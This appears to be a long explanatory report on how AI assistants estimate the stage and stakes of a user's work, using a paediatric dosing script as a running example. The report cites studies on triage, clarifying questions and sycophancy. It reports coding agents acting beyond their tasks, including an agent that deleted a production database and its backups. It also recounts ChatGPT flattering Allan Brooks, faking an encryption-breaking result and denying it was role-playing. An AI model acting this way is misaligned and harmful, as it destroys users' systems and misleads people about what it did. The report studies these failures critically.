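The agreement is still modest. If raters call half the examples high-stakes, they will agree half the time by chance, and 77.6% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.55. On the Aya prompts, where the right answer often depended on cultural background, two people agreed only 58% of the time, not much better than chance. The examples also came from datasets whose ambiguous cases had already been removed, and the raters were colleagues on the same project. Raters with different backgrounds, such as a ward pharmacist and a software engineer judging the dosing script, might disagree more.

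### How many flags would be right

How far anyone can trust a flag depends partly on the base rate, which is how common something is before considering evidence about the particular case. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations and 2% of them are high-stakes (an invented figure). A probe that finds 43% of the 200 high-stakes conversations flags 86 and misses 114. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 low-stakes conversations. Of the 184 flags, 86 are correct, or about 47%.

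In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

bd/(bd + (1 − b)f).

The next table applies this to 10,000 conversations, using the same probe. The first two base rates are invented. The third, 7.8%, is the share of all conversations that Shao and colleagues' rating model labeled as having a high-stakes task, in response to a separate question. The last is the share of high-stakes conversations in McKenzie's balanced test data.

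| Base rate | High-stakes cases | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 4% | 6 |
| 2% | 200 | 86 | 98 | 47% | 114 |
| 7.8% | 780 | 335 | 92 | 78% | 445 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,150 | 50 | 98% | 2,850 |

The share of missed cases stays at 57% no matter how common high-stakes conversations are. The best language model would do somewhat better. At a base rate of 2%, it would find 110 of the 200 cases, and 53% of its flags would be correct.

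The base rate depends on what counts as high-stakes. The 7.8% figure covers contracts, regulatory filings and large software releases, and the dosing script might not count under those instructions. A classifier prompt in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) counts any advice that could significantly affect health or physical safety, as well as serious legal, financial and security matters. Under that definition the script counts, and so would many ordinary conversations about medicines. Conversations about safety-critical research are probably far rarer than 7.8%, and the first row may be more accurate for those.

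The two definitions also treat early work differently. Shao's lowest tier includes "exploring ideas", so it would include the first sketch of a rule for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The other prompt excludes hypothetical talk only if there is also no plausible route to serious harm, so it would not exclude that sketch. The second approach is better for research, where early work can already have high stakes.

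How many false flags a developer can accept depends on what a flag triggers. If it only makes the assistant check the units again, a false flag does little harm, and the developer can accept many more of them to miss fewer high-stakes cases. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could work with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. At 30%, a filter that found 90% of high-stakes cases (again an invented detection rate) would pass on 180 of the 200 cases along with 2,940 harmless ones. Fewer than 6% of those flags would be correct, which is far too few if each one alarmed a user. But a larger model could then read 3,120 conversations carefully instead of 10,000.

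In their own trial of this idea, the probe scored every conversation, and a language model also scored those with the least certain probe scores. The combination usually did better than either alone for the same amount of computation. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, the model that required the most computation. Adding the probe reduced the computation needed but did not improve accuracy.

### Judging severity in medical conversations

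Medicine has the most developed tests of a closely related skill, triage, which is deciding how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

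The service did worst at the two extremes of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed no doctor (64.8%), it advised more care than necessary. The emergency figure comes from only four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the service made no such error.

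The asthma replies show how someone judging stakes can miss a developing emergency. The service recognised emergencies that were already obvious, but in this case it identified the rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early warning and then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The dosing script is similar, since it gives the right answer until somebody enters a weight in pounds.

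Other people's opinions affected the estimate too. In borderline cases, 13.3% of recommendations changed when family or friends were said to have played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care. A researcher's remark that her supervisor thinks the script is fine may have a similar effect, though nobody has tested that.

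How much of the 51.6% is due to the model rather than the test is open to dispute. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on one version of each of the 60 original cases. On the same four emergencies, the models gave too low a level in 17% of responses with the original format, and in 50% when they could answer a patient's message in their own words.

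In all of those free-text errors, the model told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no such level, so the judges marked that advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". 60% of the free-text answers also made the advice depend on something the patient should check first, which a single letter can't express. An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option for an asthma case in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

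The two experiments show that a severity score depends on the scale as well as the model, but not which format is fairer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't have access to ChatGPT Health itself, so the original finding about that product still stands as a result for one format. Their work makes it unsafe to read 51.6% as the rate at which AI systems in general miss emergencies.

Newer models still make errors of this kind. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In high-risk cases the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, so an average across all cases understates how often a model makes this error when the risk is high.

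The mix of cases can also inflate a triage score, much as it does for the probe. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89%, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The six models tested were also better at spotting emergencies than at distinguishing patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could wait at home. They would probably score lower in a clinic where most patients have routine problems.

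### Prototype or production code

For code, the stakes depend largely on whether it is a prototype or in production, with people or other systems relying on it. No study described here tests whether a model can tell which it is by reading the code. The closest evidence is on what coding agents do when given an instruction that specifies whether the code is in production.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service or deleting an old branch of code, from documented incidents and known software behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task. Half set the operation somewhere contained, and half set it on a shared or production system where a mistake would affect other people and could not be undone. The instructions also varied in how clearly they stated the action and identified its target. The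 files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording.

Placing the task in production barely made the agents less willing to act. Across five combinations of agent and model, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, either by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. Vague targets caused most of the changes to the wrong thing. For example, an agent that couldn't tell which configuration was "the old one" tended to guess.

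These agents may have recognised production and gone ahead anyway. If a user names the exact service to restart, restarting it is right, whether or not it is in production. The agents' weak response to production cues is worrying mainly when the instruction is vague, because that is when higher stakes should make an agent stop. Ji and colleagues also ran the agents without a human approval step, so the results show what the agents would do on their own judgement.

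They cite a 2026 case in which an agent was reportedly working on a task for PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. The user meant the agent to work in a staging environment, a copy for testing, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups.

The files around the dosing script are more likely than its code to show whether it is in production. Sample weights typed into the script suggest a prototype. A connection to the ward's patient records or a scheduled job that runs the script every morning suggests that people already rely on it.

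## Choosing whether to answer, state an assumption or ask

Once an assistant has estimated the stage and the stakes, it still has to decide what to send. For the researcher's "Can you look this over?" it has four main options:

- Light feedback: "Dosing by weight is a sensible starting point, and the methods section reads well. You might add a line on how staff will weigh the patients."
- Full critique: "Nobody should use this script on patients yet. It never checks whether a weight is in kilograms or pounds, so it can more than double a child's dose. It also has no upper limit. The methods section doesn't say how you round doses, and..." (this continues for a page).
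- Clarifying question: "Is anyone about to use this script on patients, or are you still working out the approach?"
- Conditional reply, which says what follows under each plausible stage: "The script never checks units, so a weight in pounds gives more than twice the right dose. If you're still exploring, that can wait, and the bigger question is whether weight alone should set the dose. If a ward will use the script soon, hold it back until someone has fixed this and a pharmacist has checked the output."

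The light feedback misses the unit error because the assistant only skimmed the script. The costs below assume light feedback of this kind.

### Putting a cost on each reply

The penalties in this example are invented, and 1 unit is the bother of answering a short question. Light feedback has a penalty of 20 if release is close, because errors get through, and 0 otherwise. A full critique has a penalty of 3 if the work is unfinished, because the researcher has to read a page of comments on text she may delete, and 0 if release is close. A question has a penalty of 1 in either case, provided that she answers it and the assistant then gives the right reply.

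If p is the probability that release is close, the expected costs are

light feedback: 20p
full critique: 3(1 − p)
question: 1.

When the researcher's "It goes out tonight" conflicted with her "[cite]" placeholder, the chance of release came to 34%. At that probability, the expected loss is 6.8 for light feedback, about 2.0 for a full critique and 1 for a question. Light feedback is the worst choice, even though the work is probably still unfinished.

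A full critique beats light feedback when 3(1 − p) < 20p, or when p is above 3/23 (about 13%). A question beats light feedback when 20p > 1, or when p is above 5%, and it beats a full critique when 3(1 − p) > 1, or when p is below about 67%. The assistant should therefore give light feedback when p is below 5%, ask when p is between 5% and 67%, and give a full critique when p is above 67%. The 13% threshold matters only when the assistant can't ask, for instance when it is working overnight and nobody is there to reply.

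Now suppose the script is safety-critical and light feedback before release costs 500.

| | Light feedback before release costs 20 | It costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full critique beats light feedback when p is above | 13% | 0.6% |
| Question beats light feedback when p is above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Question beats full critique when p is below | 67% | 67% |

If the assistant can't ask, a 1% chance that a ward is about to use the script is now enough to justify a full critique. The 67% threshold doesn't change, because the error gets caught whether the assistant asks a question or gives a full critique.

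That last assumption makes asking look safer than it is, because the researcher may not see the question until tomorrow and the ward may use the script in the meantime. If there is a 2% chance of this when release is close, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.34 × 0.02 × 500 = 4.4, and a full critique at 2.0 is better. With the original loss of 20 instead of 500, the same delay adds only about 0.1, so asking is still better. High stakes make it more important to know the stage, but they also make it more dangerous to delay a warning in order to ask.

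The assistant can get round this by reporting the unit error first and then asking about the rest.

### What makes a question worth asking

This approach is older than language models. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with treating an assistant's initiative as a decision under uncertainty, in which the assistant weighs acting against the disruption of interrupting, the value of a dialogue and the option of waiting.

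Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the idea into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the answers and works out how good its best action would be after each one. The value of the question is

(average value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now).

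The assistant asks only if the answer would reduce the expected loss by more than the question burdens the user. In the dosing example, the best action without asking is a full critique, which has an expected loss of 2.0. A truthful answer would reduce that to 0, and the question's burden is only 1, so the assistant asks.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the value of a right answer and the penalty for asking a question, and a research assistant would have to estimate both. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, also recommends asking only when the information is worth the interruption, but doesn't quantify the burden of an interruption.

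An assistant can use the rule to spot useless questions even without figures. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, a question has no positive information value if its answer wouldn't change what the agent believes, what it may do or how good its options are. "Would you like me to mention errors that could harm a patient?" is such a question, because the assistant should mention them whatever she answers. "Is the trial design still open?" is much better, because the answer decides whether she gets three paragraphs on the design or none.

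### Stating an assumption

An assistant can also give light feedback and, as OpenAI advises, state its assumption that the work is still exploratory. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts the user's possible correction as part of the value of acting, because a correction gives the assistant information, much as an answer to a question would.

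Suppose correcting a wrong assumption has a loss of 2, because she has to read the wrong reply and write back. If she always corrects it, the expected loss at 34% is 0.34 × 2 = 0.68, which is less than the loss from asking. If she overlooks one wrong assumption in ten, the expected loss rises to 0.34 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.3, and asking is better. The two options are equal when she overlooks about 5%. For the safety-critical script, where the loss is 500 instead of 20, they are equal at about 0.2%, and few people read that carefully. An assistant can therefore reasonably assume that a limerick is unfinished and say so, but it shouldn't rely on stating its assumption when a missed error could harm patients.

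### When a conditional reply beats a question

A conditional reply saves the researcher a turn but makes her read advice for situations she isn't in. Suppose answering a question is a burden of 1 and reading each unneeded branch is a burden of 0.4. With two plausible stages, she reads one unneeded branch, so the conditional reply is better. With three stages the burden is 0.8, and with four it is 1.2, so asking is better. If the branches were longer, say a page each with a burden of 1.5, asking would be better even with two stages.

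A conditional reply therefore suits cases where the request has few plausible readings, the advice for each is short, and much of it applies to all of them. The dosing script fits, since the unit error comes first either way and most of the other advice depends on whether anyone will use the script soon. Unlike a question, a conditional reply is useful even if she never writes back.

Research on ambiguous questions gives some support to this division. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest giving several answers when a request has only a few possible interpretations. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models made more wrong assumptions as the number of plausible interpretations grew. *AQuA* (2026) tested two small models on 100 highly ambiguous questions about images. After one hint about what the user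 meant, one model answered 73% correctly and the other 80%, without having to list every possible answer.

Conditional replies also depend on the assistant thinking of the right possibilities. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that a list of interpretations from an untrained model helped on one set of questions but hurt on another, where the interpretations were poor. It proposes a hybrid that offers the interpretations as options and lets the user type something else. In the dosing example, the assistant could end with "If neither of these fits, tell me where the script is going," because the script may be for a journal supplement, which is neither exploration nor use on a ward.

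### How often models ask

Language models seldom ask clarifying questions unless told to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge ambiguity, but when the task was to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

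Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask clarifying questions even less often. If pasted text works the same way, the researcher's methods section may make a question less likely by giving the model plenty of material to respond to. The models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so an instruction to ask whenever a request seems ambiguous would produce many needless questions. All ten models are old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

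In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. They first collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers. In 176 of the 203 cases where the researchers had to reword a question, the final version contained information that the first one lacked. The most common additions were the scope (45%), a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

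Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three research benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. The agents asked for clarification in 0% to 18% of runs, depending on the agent, the benchmark and the missing detail. In most conditions, they usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When all three kinds of detail were missing, the agents' scores for meeting the original need fell by 26% to 65%. For example, when a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the surgery, the report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score halved.

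The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a researcher who checked them would have found the claims well supported, even though the report answered the wrong question.

In three of the four conditions, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing missing. Agents probably notice a gap more often when it is large, as Wen and colleagues point out, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Nobody could correct the assumption before the score was final, and allowing correction is the main reason to state one. The missing details also had little to do with the stage of research. Preferences about the answer were the most closely related to it, and removing those usually reduced quality the least.

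### Whether asking improves the result

The clearest gains from asking come from coding. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems until important details were missing. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and had the full description. When the coding agents had to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than when they worked from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got when given the full description.

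The agents had no choice about asking in that test. In another, they received either a full or a shortened description and could decide whether to ask.

| Model | Told it may ask: asked needlessly | Told it may ask: failed to ask | Told asking is critical: asked needlessly | Told asking is critical: failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
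| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

When encouraged more strongly to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen asked nothing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. A hospital that adds "ask if anything is unclear" to its system prompt can't know which of these behaviours it will get until it tests the model. These models are out of date, so the differences between them matter more than the exact figures.

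The two Claude Sonnet models, which were the best questioners, searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They used about four questions per problem, while Qwen, when forced to ask, used six and learned only slightly more. An agent with access to the researcher's folder should likewise check whether a scheduled job runs the script every morning before asking her if it is in use.

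According to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), models in a test called MediQ made less accurate diagnoses when prompted to ask patients follow-up questions. Poor questions may be part of the reason. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), models acting as doctors scored at most 0.385 for covering the relevant information. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which grades replies to health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote, treats seeking missing context as a separate skill.

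*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which ten models asked too little throughout, and their questioning became less adequate as the dialogue went on. A researcher who discusses her trial for an hour before pasting in the script may be less likely to be asked the question she needs than someone who starts with the script.

### Training models to ask

Zhang and colleagues partly blame the usual training method. People who rate a model's replies normally see only the next one, and a complete answer looks better than a question even if it answers the wrong thing. They propose judging the question by what happens afterwards instead.

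They simulated several users who sent the same words but wanted different answers. The model asked a question, each simulated user replied, and the model answered. The training favoured whichever first reply, a question or a direct answer, led to the right answer for the most users, and ties went to answering directly.

They tested this with three small models on factual questions and scored the answers with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Models that answered directly scored 21 to 25. Models that always asked scored 28 to 31 when their training used an ordinary rating model to rank their questions, and 33 to 37 when it used the simulated later turns instead.

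Deciding when to ask was harder. A version that could choose whether to ask did so in about 60% of cases and scored only 24 to 29. With Llama 2, one of the models, its choices matched human labels of question ambiguity 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choices.

The simulated user also had access to the desired answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that revealed the answer, but subtler hints may have remained. That could help explain why asking also improved scores on questions that weren't ambiguous. A real researcher often doesn't know the answer, but she knows whether her paper is due tonight, so the method may suit questions about stage better than questions about facts.

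Later work rewards the two skills separately. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They trained models with one reward for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely, and another for asking only when a request is ambiguous. Nobody seems to have applied either method to research stage. A developer could simulate researchers at different stages who all write "Can you look this over?" and reward the model for asking a question that leads to a suitable reply for each of them.

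### How users react to questions

People tend to accept questions from an assistant, at least when the questions are few and easy. In a small study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered at once and asked afterwards. But the ask-first design served some of the participants' needs poorly, so the team's next versions gave an immediate answer along with the questions.

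*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. This half was more satisfied than the other (5.3 compared with 4.9 out of 7), and only 17% of them agreed that the questions took extra effort.

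People who had answered the assistant's questions also checked its replies less. They spent 55 seconds on average reading each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. Every participant received two replies that broke one of the stated requirements, for example by suggesting a lock that would arrive after the deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% of faults in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of faults elsewhere. The replies to this group fitted their stated preferences, which may have caused some of the effect.

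Suppose the assistant asks the researcher whether her script is for patients, she says yes, and it then fails to notice that the script sets no upper limit on the dose. If she behaves like these participants, she is less likely to notice the gap than if the assistant had never asked. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems should themselves do extra checks on the parts of a reply that their questions covered. However, their participants had nothing to lose from a bad lock, and a researcher with patients in mind may read more carefully.

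There is little direct evidence on what annoys people. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on search in which good clarifying questions helped people and poor ones hindered them. Among the coding agents, DeepSeek-V2 asked poor questions about details of the code that the user probably wouldn't know, and some agents asked for facts already in the files. "Which rounding convention does your hospital's prescribing system use internally?" would be a bad first question for the researcher, because she would have to ring someone to find out and the assistant can report the unit error without the answer.

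### When a statement and the evidence disagree

Even after the assistant asks a question, the evidence may conflict. For example, the researcher may say the script is only a sketch, but the code connects to the ward's patient records. One proposed rule lets the assistant raise its level of care in response to implicit cues, but lower it only in response to an explicit statement.

| What the researcher says | What the assistant can see | What the rule implies |
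|---|---|---|
| "It's only a sketch" | A connection to the ward's records | Warn her once |
| "The ward starts using it today" | A "TODO" in the code | Keep the level of care high |
| Nothing | A cheerful tone and several typos | Don't relax because of the tone |
| "I know, that's the test server" | The same connection to the records | Relax again |

No study described here has tested the rule, so the case for it rests on the same argument as OpenAI's rule that agents treat side effects as real. If reading a one-sentence warning does her 0.1 units of harm and silence about a live script does 500, the warning is worth giving whenever the chance that the script is live exceeds 0.02%. A script connected to patient records is surely more likely than that to be live. If silence does only 20 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 0.5%.

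One objection to the rule is that it overrides people who know their own work. The researcher set up that connection, and an assistant that doubts her because of one line of code may be wrong and patronising. An expert who gets such warnings every day will also stop reading them.

One brief warning leaves the choice with her. "This connects to something called ward_records, so check that it isn't live before you run it" takes a few seconds to read, and then the assistant does what she asked. This answers the objection only if the assistant gives the warning once and then helps without demanding proof. If it repeats the warning in 30 replies, the total burden reaches 3, as much as an unwanted full critique. If it refuses to discuss her idea until she proves that the server is a test server, it has taken the choice away. An agent that is about to run the script itself has to stop and wait for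 her answer, since a warning after the script has run is useless, and in that case the rule does take away some of her control over her time.

Another fault is that, read literally, the rule lets the assistant become less careful only after an explicit statement. Suppose a user mentions an overdose on a children's ward, and ten messages later it becomes clear that they are writing a crime novel. They never said "this is fiction", but it would be absurd for the assistant to keep reviewing the plot as a clinical protocol. The rule needs an exception for evidence that the assistant misread the original cue. It also needs a sensible starting level of care, based on the ordinary estimate of stage and stakes. With those two changes, the rule seems right for safety-critical work, though it hardly matters for low-stakes tasks such as writing a birthday limerick.

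### Looking for flaws and reporting them

All the calculations so far assume that an assistant giving light feedback has also checked the script less closely. An assistant could instead check the script equally closely at every stage and use the stage only to choose the order and wording of its feedback. The researcher would then hear about the unit error whatever the stage, either in a passing remark or in the opening line.

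This makes a wrong guess about the stage much less harmful. Suppose light feedback after a close look carries a loss of 4 before release instead of 20, because the researcher learns of the serious error and misses only some smaller ones. Asking is then better than light feedback only when the chance of release is above 25%, up from 5%. A full critique is better than light feedback only when that chance is above 3/7, or 43%, up from 13%. The assistant can ask fewer questions, and when it mistakes a finished script for a sketch, the researcher still hears about the problem with the units.

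The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives the proposal some indirect support. If people check less once they feel that an assistant has understood them, the assistant can't leave the checking to them. But the experiment was about shopping and travel, so applying its result to research is an inference.

The proposal takes time. If a close look takes 20 seconds (another invented figure), a brainstorm of 30 short messages would include ten minutes of waiting, and most of the ideas checked would be dropped by the end. It also takes up the user's attention. An assistant that finds 15 flaws is likely to list them all, including some false alarms, which a thorough search also turns up. An idea that someone had a minute ago has no sample size or error handling yet, and pointing that out doesn't help.

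The assistant should always look for errors that could injure someone or would undermine the whole idea, and check again only when the relevant part changes. It can leave citation formats and inconsistent rounding in a table until the researcher is finalising. But inconsistent rounding in the script affects a dose, so the assistant should always look for it.

If the assistant leaves out smaller problems it found, it should tell her, so that she doesn't assume the list is complete. "I've left out some minor points, which I can list before you submit" is enough.

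## How stage and stakes are misread

An assistant can think a piece of work is at an earlier or later stage than it is, and it can judge the stakes too low or too high. The four errors might look like this with the dosing script.

| Error | What is true | What the assistant assumes | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage too early | A ward starts using the script today | She is trying out an idea | A friendly discussion of dosing by weight, with the unit error in passing or missing |
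| Stage too late | She had the idea ten minutes ago | The paper goes to a journal tonight | Comma corrections in a paragraph she is about to delete |
| Stakes too low | Nurses will use the script for children | It is a coding exercise with made-up patients | Tips for tidier code |
| Stakes too high | She is recalculating doses from ten-year-old records | A child is about to receive the dose | Advice in every reply to consult a pharmacist |

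### Stage judged too early

A single misleading cue can make an assistant misread the stage of the work. A "TODO" in a script suggests a draft, even if a hospital ward has been using the script since spring. If the researcher needs her method checked and notices that the assistant is discussing alternatives instead, she can correct it in a sentence.

A misreading of the stage is harder to catch when the assistant read it correctly at first and the work has since moved on. Suppose a researcher opens with "What if we dosed by weight?" and forty messages later asks for help with an email to the ward manager. She doesn't announce a new stage, and most of the conversation still suggests that she is exploring.

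Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when they receive a task in pieces. They split instructions from existing tests into smaller ones that together gave the same information. Models averaged 90% when they had the whole instruction at the start and 65% when it came over several turns. Performance fell in every model tested, from a small open one to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when the conversation had only two turns. Models that made a mistake during the conversation did not recover from it.

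Those models are old now, and the later messages only filled in details of a fixed task. A change of stage may be harder to handle, because it makes some earlier messages outdated.

A conversation can move far from its opening question, as it did for Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks he spent some 300 hours talking to it and came to believe, wrongly, that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages.

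The fullest account is DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation for which Brooks supplied his entire chat history. Brooks has since sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces some of the messages with their dates, though its claims about OpenAI are allegations. Most of the dates below come from Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), a magazine account of the case.

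| May 2025 | What Brooks did | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Asked about pi, then remarked that mathematics seemed a 2D approach to a 4D world | Called the remark "incredibly insightful" |
| 8 | Decided to mail a patent application | Told him the theory was worth patenting and suggested trying it on cryptography |
| By 13 | Asked for proof | Claimed to have broken encryption |
| 13 | Asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop | Denied it |
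| 15 | Wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others | Prepared the documents he sent |
| 17 | Worried about what he had revealed | Told him that a security agency was probably watching him |
| 24 | Put the claims to Google's Gemini in neutral terms | Defended the claims, then admitted they were false |

Brooks first moved from speculation to planning on 8 May, when he decided to apply for a patent. He moved to action on 15 May, when he wrote to officials. This was release in the sense used here because he was asking people outside the conversation to rely on the claim.

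The false proof came between those two dates and probably did the most to make the second step possible. According to DT Next, ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack encryption, and when they made little progress, it faked success. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the investigation and found neither convincing. Brooks lacked the training to see this himself, so he now had what looked like a test result for a previously untested idea.

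ChatGPT proposed contacting the agencies and helped write the messages, so it can't simply have missed the change of stage. It still didn't become stricter about the evidence. Praising an offhand remark about pi does little harm, but ChatGPT was just as generous when the same idea was about to go to a security agency. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and any of those requests would have been a good time to reassess.

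One could also call this the opposite error, since ChatGPT treated a vague idea as ready to patent after two days. Both descriptions fit, because the idea was at an early stage but Brooks was using it as though it were finished. An assistant should check for that mismatch, but only when the work is about to be used outside the conversation, for instance when the user asks for a patent application or a letter to an official. The accounts of Brooks's three weeks mention only a handful of such moments in more than 5,000 exchanges.

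### Why the conversation did not correct itself

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, calls chatbots "improv machines". They base each reply on the conversation so far, much as improvising actors add to a scene.

New York Times reporters ran a small test that supports her view. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from different points in the conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both replied much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his theory to Gemini in a new chat on 24 May, it put the chance that he was right at "approaching 0%". The comparison is informal, and Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini, but it suggests that the conversation history contributed more to the agreement than the choice of model did.

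But starting a new chat wasn't enough by itself. Milton reports that Brooks had already tried Gemini about a week earlier. It replied that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein, which was true but didn't help him judge whether the theory was viable, and ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically. Brooks later realised that his questions had been leading. On 24 May he asked instead for the odds that such a discovery was incorrect. Similarly, the researcher would learn more by asking "What could make this script give a wrong dose?" than by asking "This is ready for the ward, isn't it?"

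Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole transcript. He said in an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but they were disconnected from the rest of its safety system. A classifier for research stage would be just as useless if the product did nothing with its output. Adler also recommends nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

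Other users have had experiences like Brooks's. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the assistants' messages. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed only moderately with the researchers' (Cohen's kappa of 0.57). Because the study included only people who reported harm, the figure doesn't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary conversations.

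Newer systems seem to differ considerably. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test by researchers in New York and London. Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm things down. That is encouraging, but a model that handles delusions well could still fail to notice that a sensible researcher's script has gone into use.

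### Keeping a record of the work

CoWriter, the AI co-author built by Amar and colleagues, includes a monitor meant to keep both the writer and the assistant from losing their place. The monitor is a language model that tracks the user's messages and changes to the document. It maintains a writing log with a checklist of the steps visited so far, the user's stated goal and a short timeline of events.

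The monitor uses the log to send the main assistant reminders about the state of the document (such as its word count and any work-in-progress markers), questions that either side has left unanswered, possible next steps, and places where the assistant has departed from its instructions.

The user can see the log too, so she can correct it. If the entry for the dosing script still reads "Goal: explore dosing by weight" when she asks for the email to the ward manager, either she or the assistant may notice the conflict. CoWriter's steps end with a final review of the document, so a developer would have to add entries for stakes and release.

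A log can also preserve a mistake. If ChatGPT had kept one for Brooks, it might well have listed "encryption broken" as a completed step, and every later reminder would have repeated the claim. Entries should therefore separate what someone has checked outside the conversation from what the assistant has only reported.

CoWriter's other safeguard, a separate reviewer agent, seems better suited to a case like his. The reviewer reads only the current document and the stated goal. It can look up the sources but never sees the chat, so it comes to the work fresh, as Gemini did on 24 May. For the dosing script, the reviewer would get the code and the sentence "A ward will use this from Monday", without the forty friendly messages before it.

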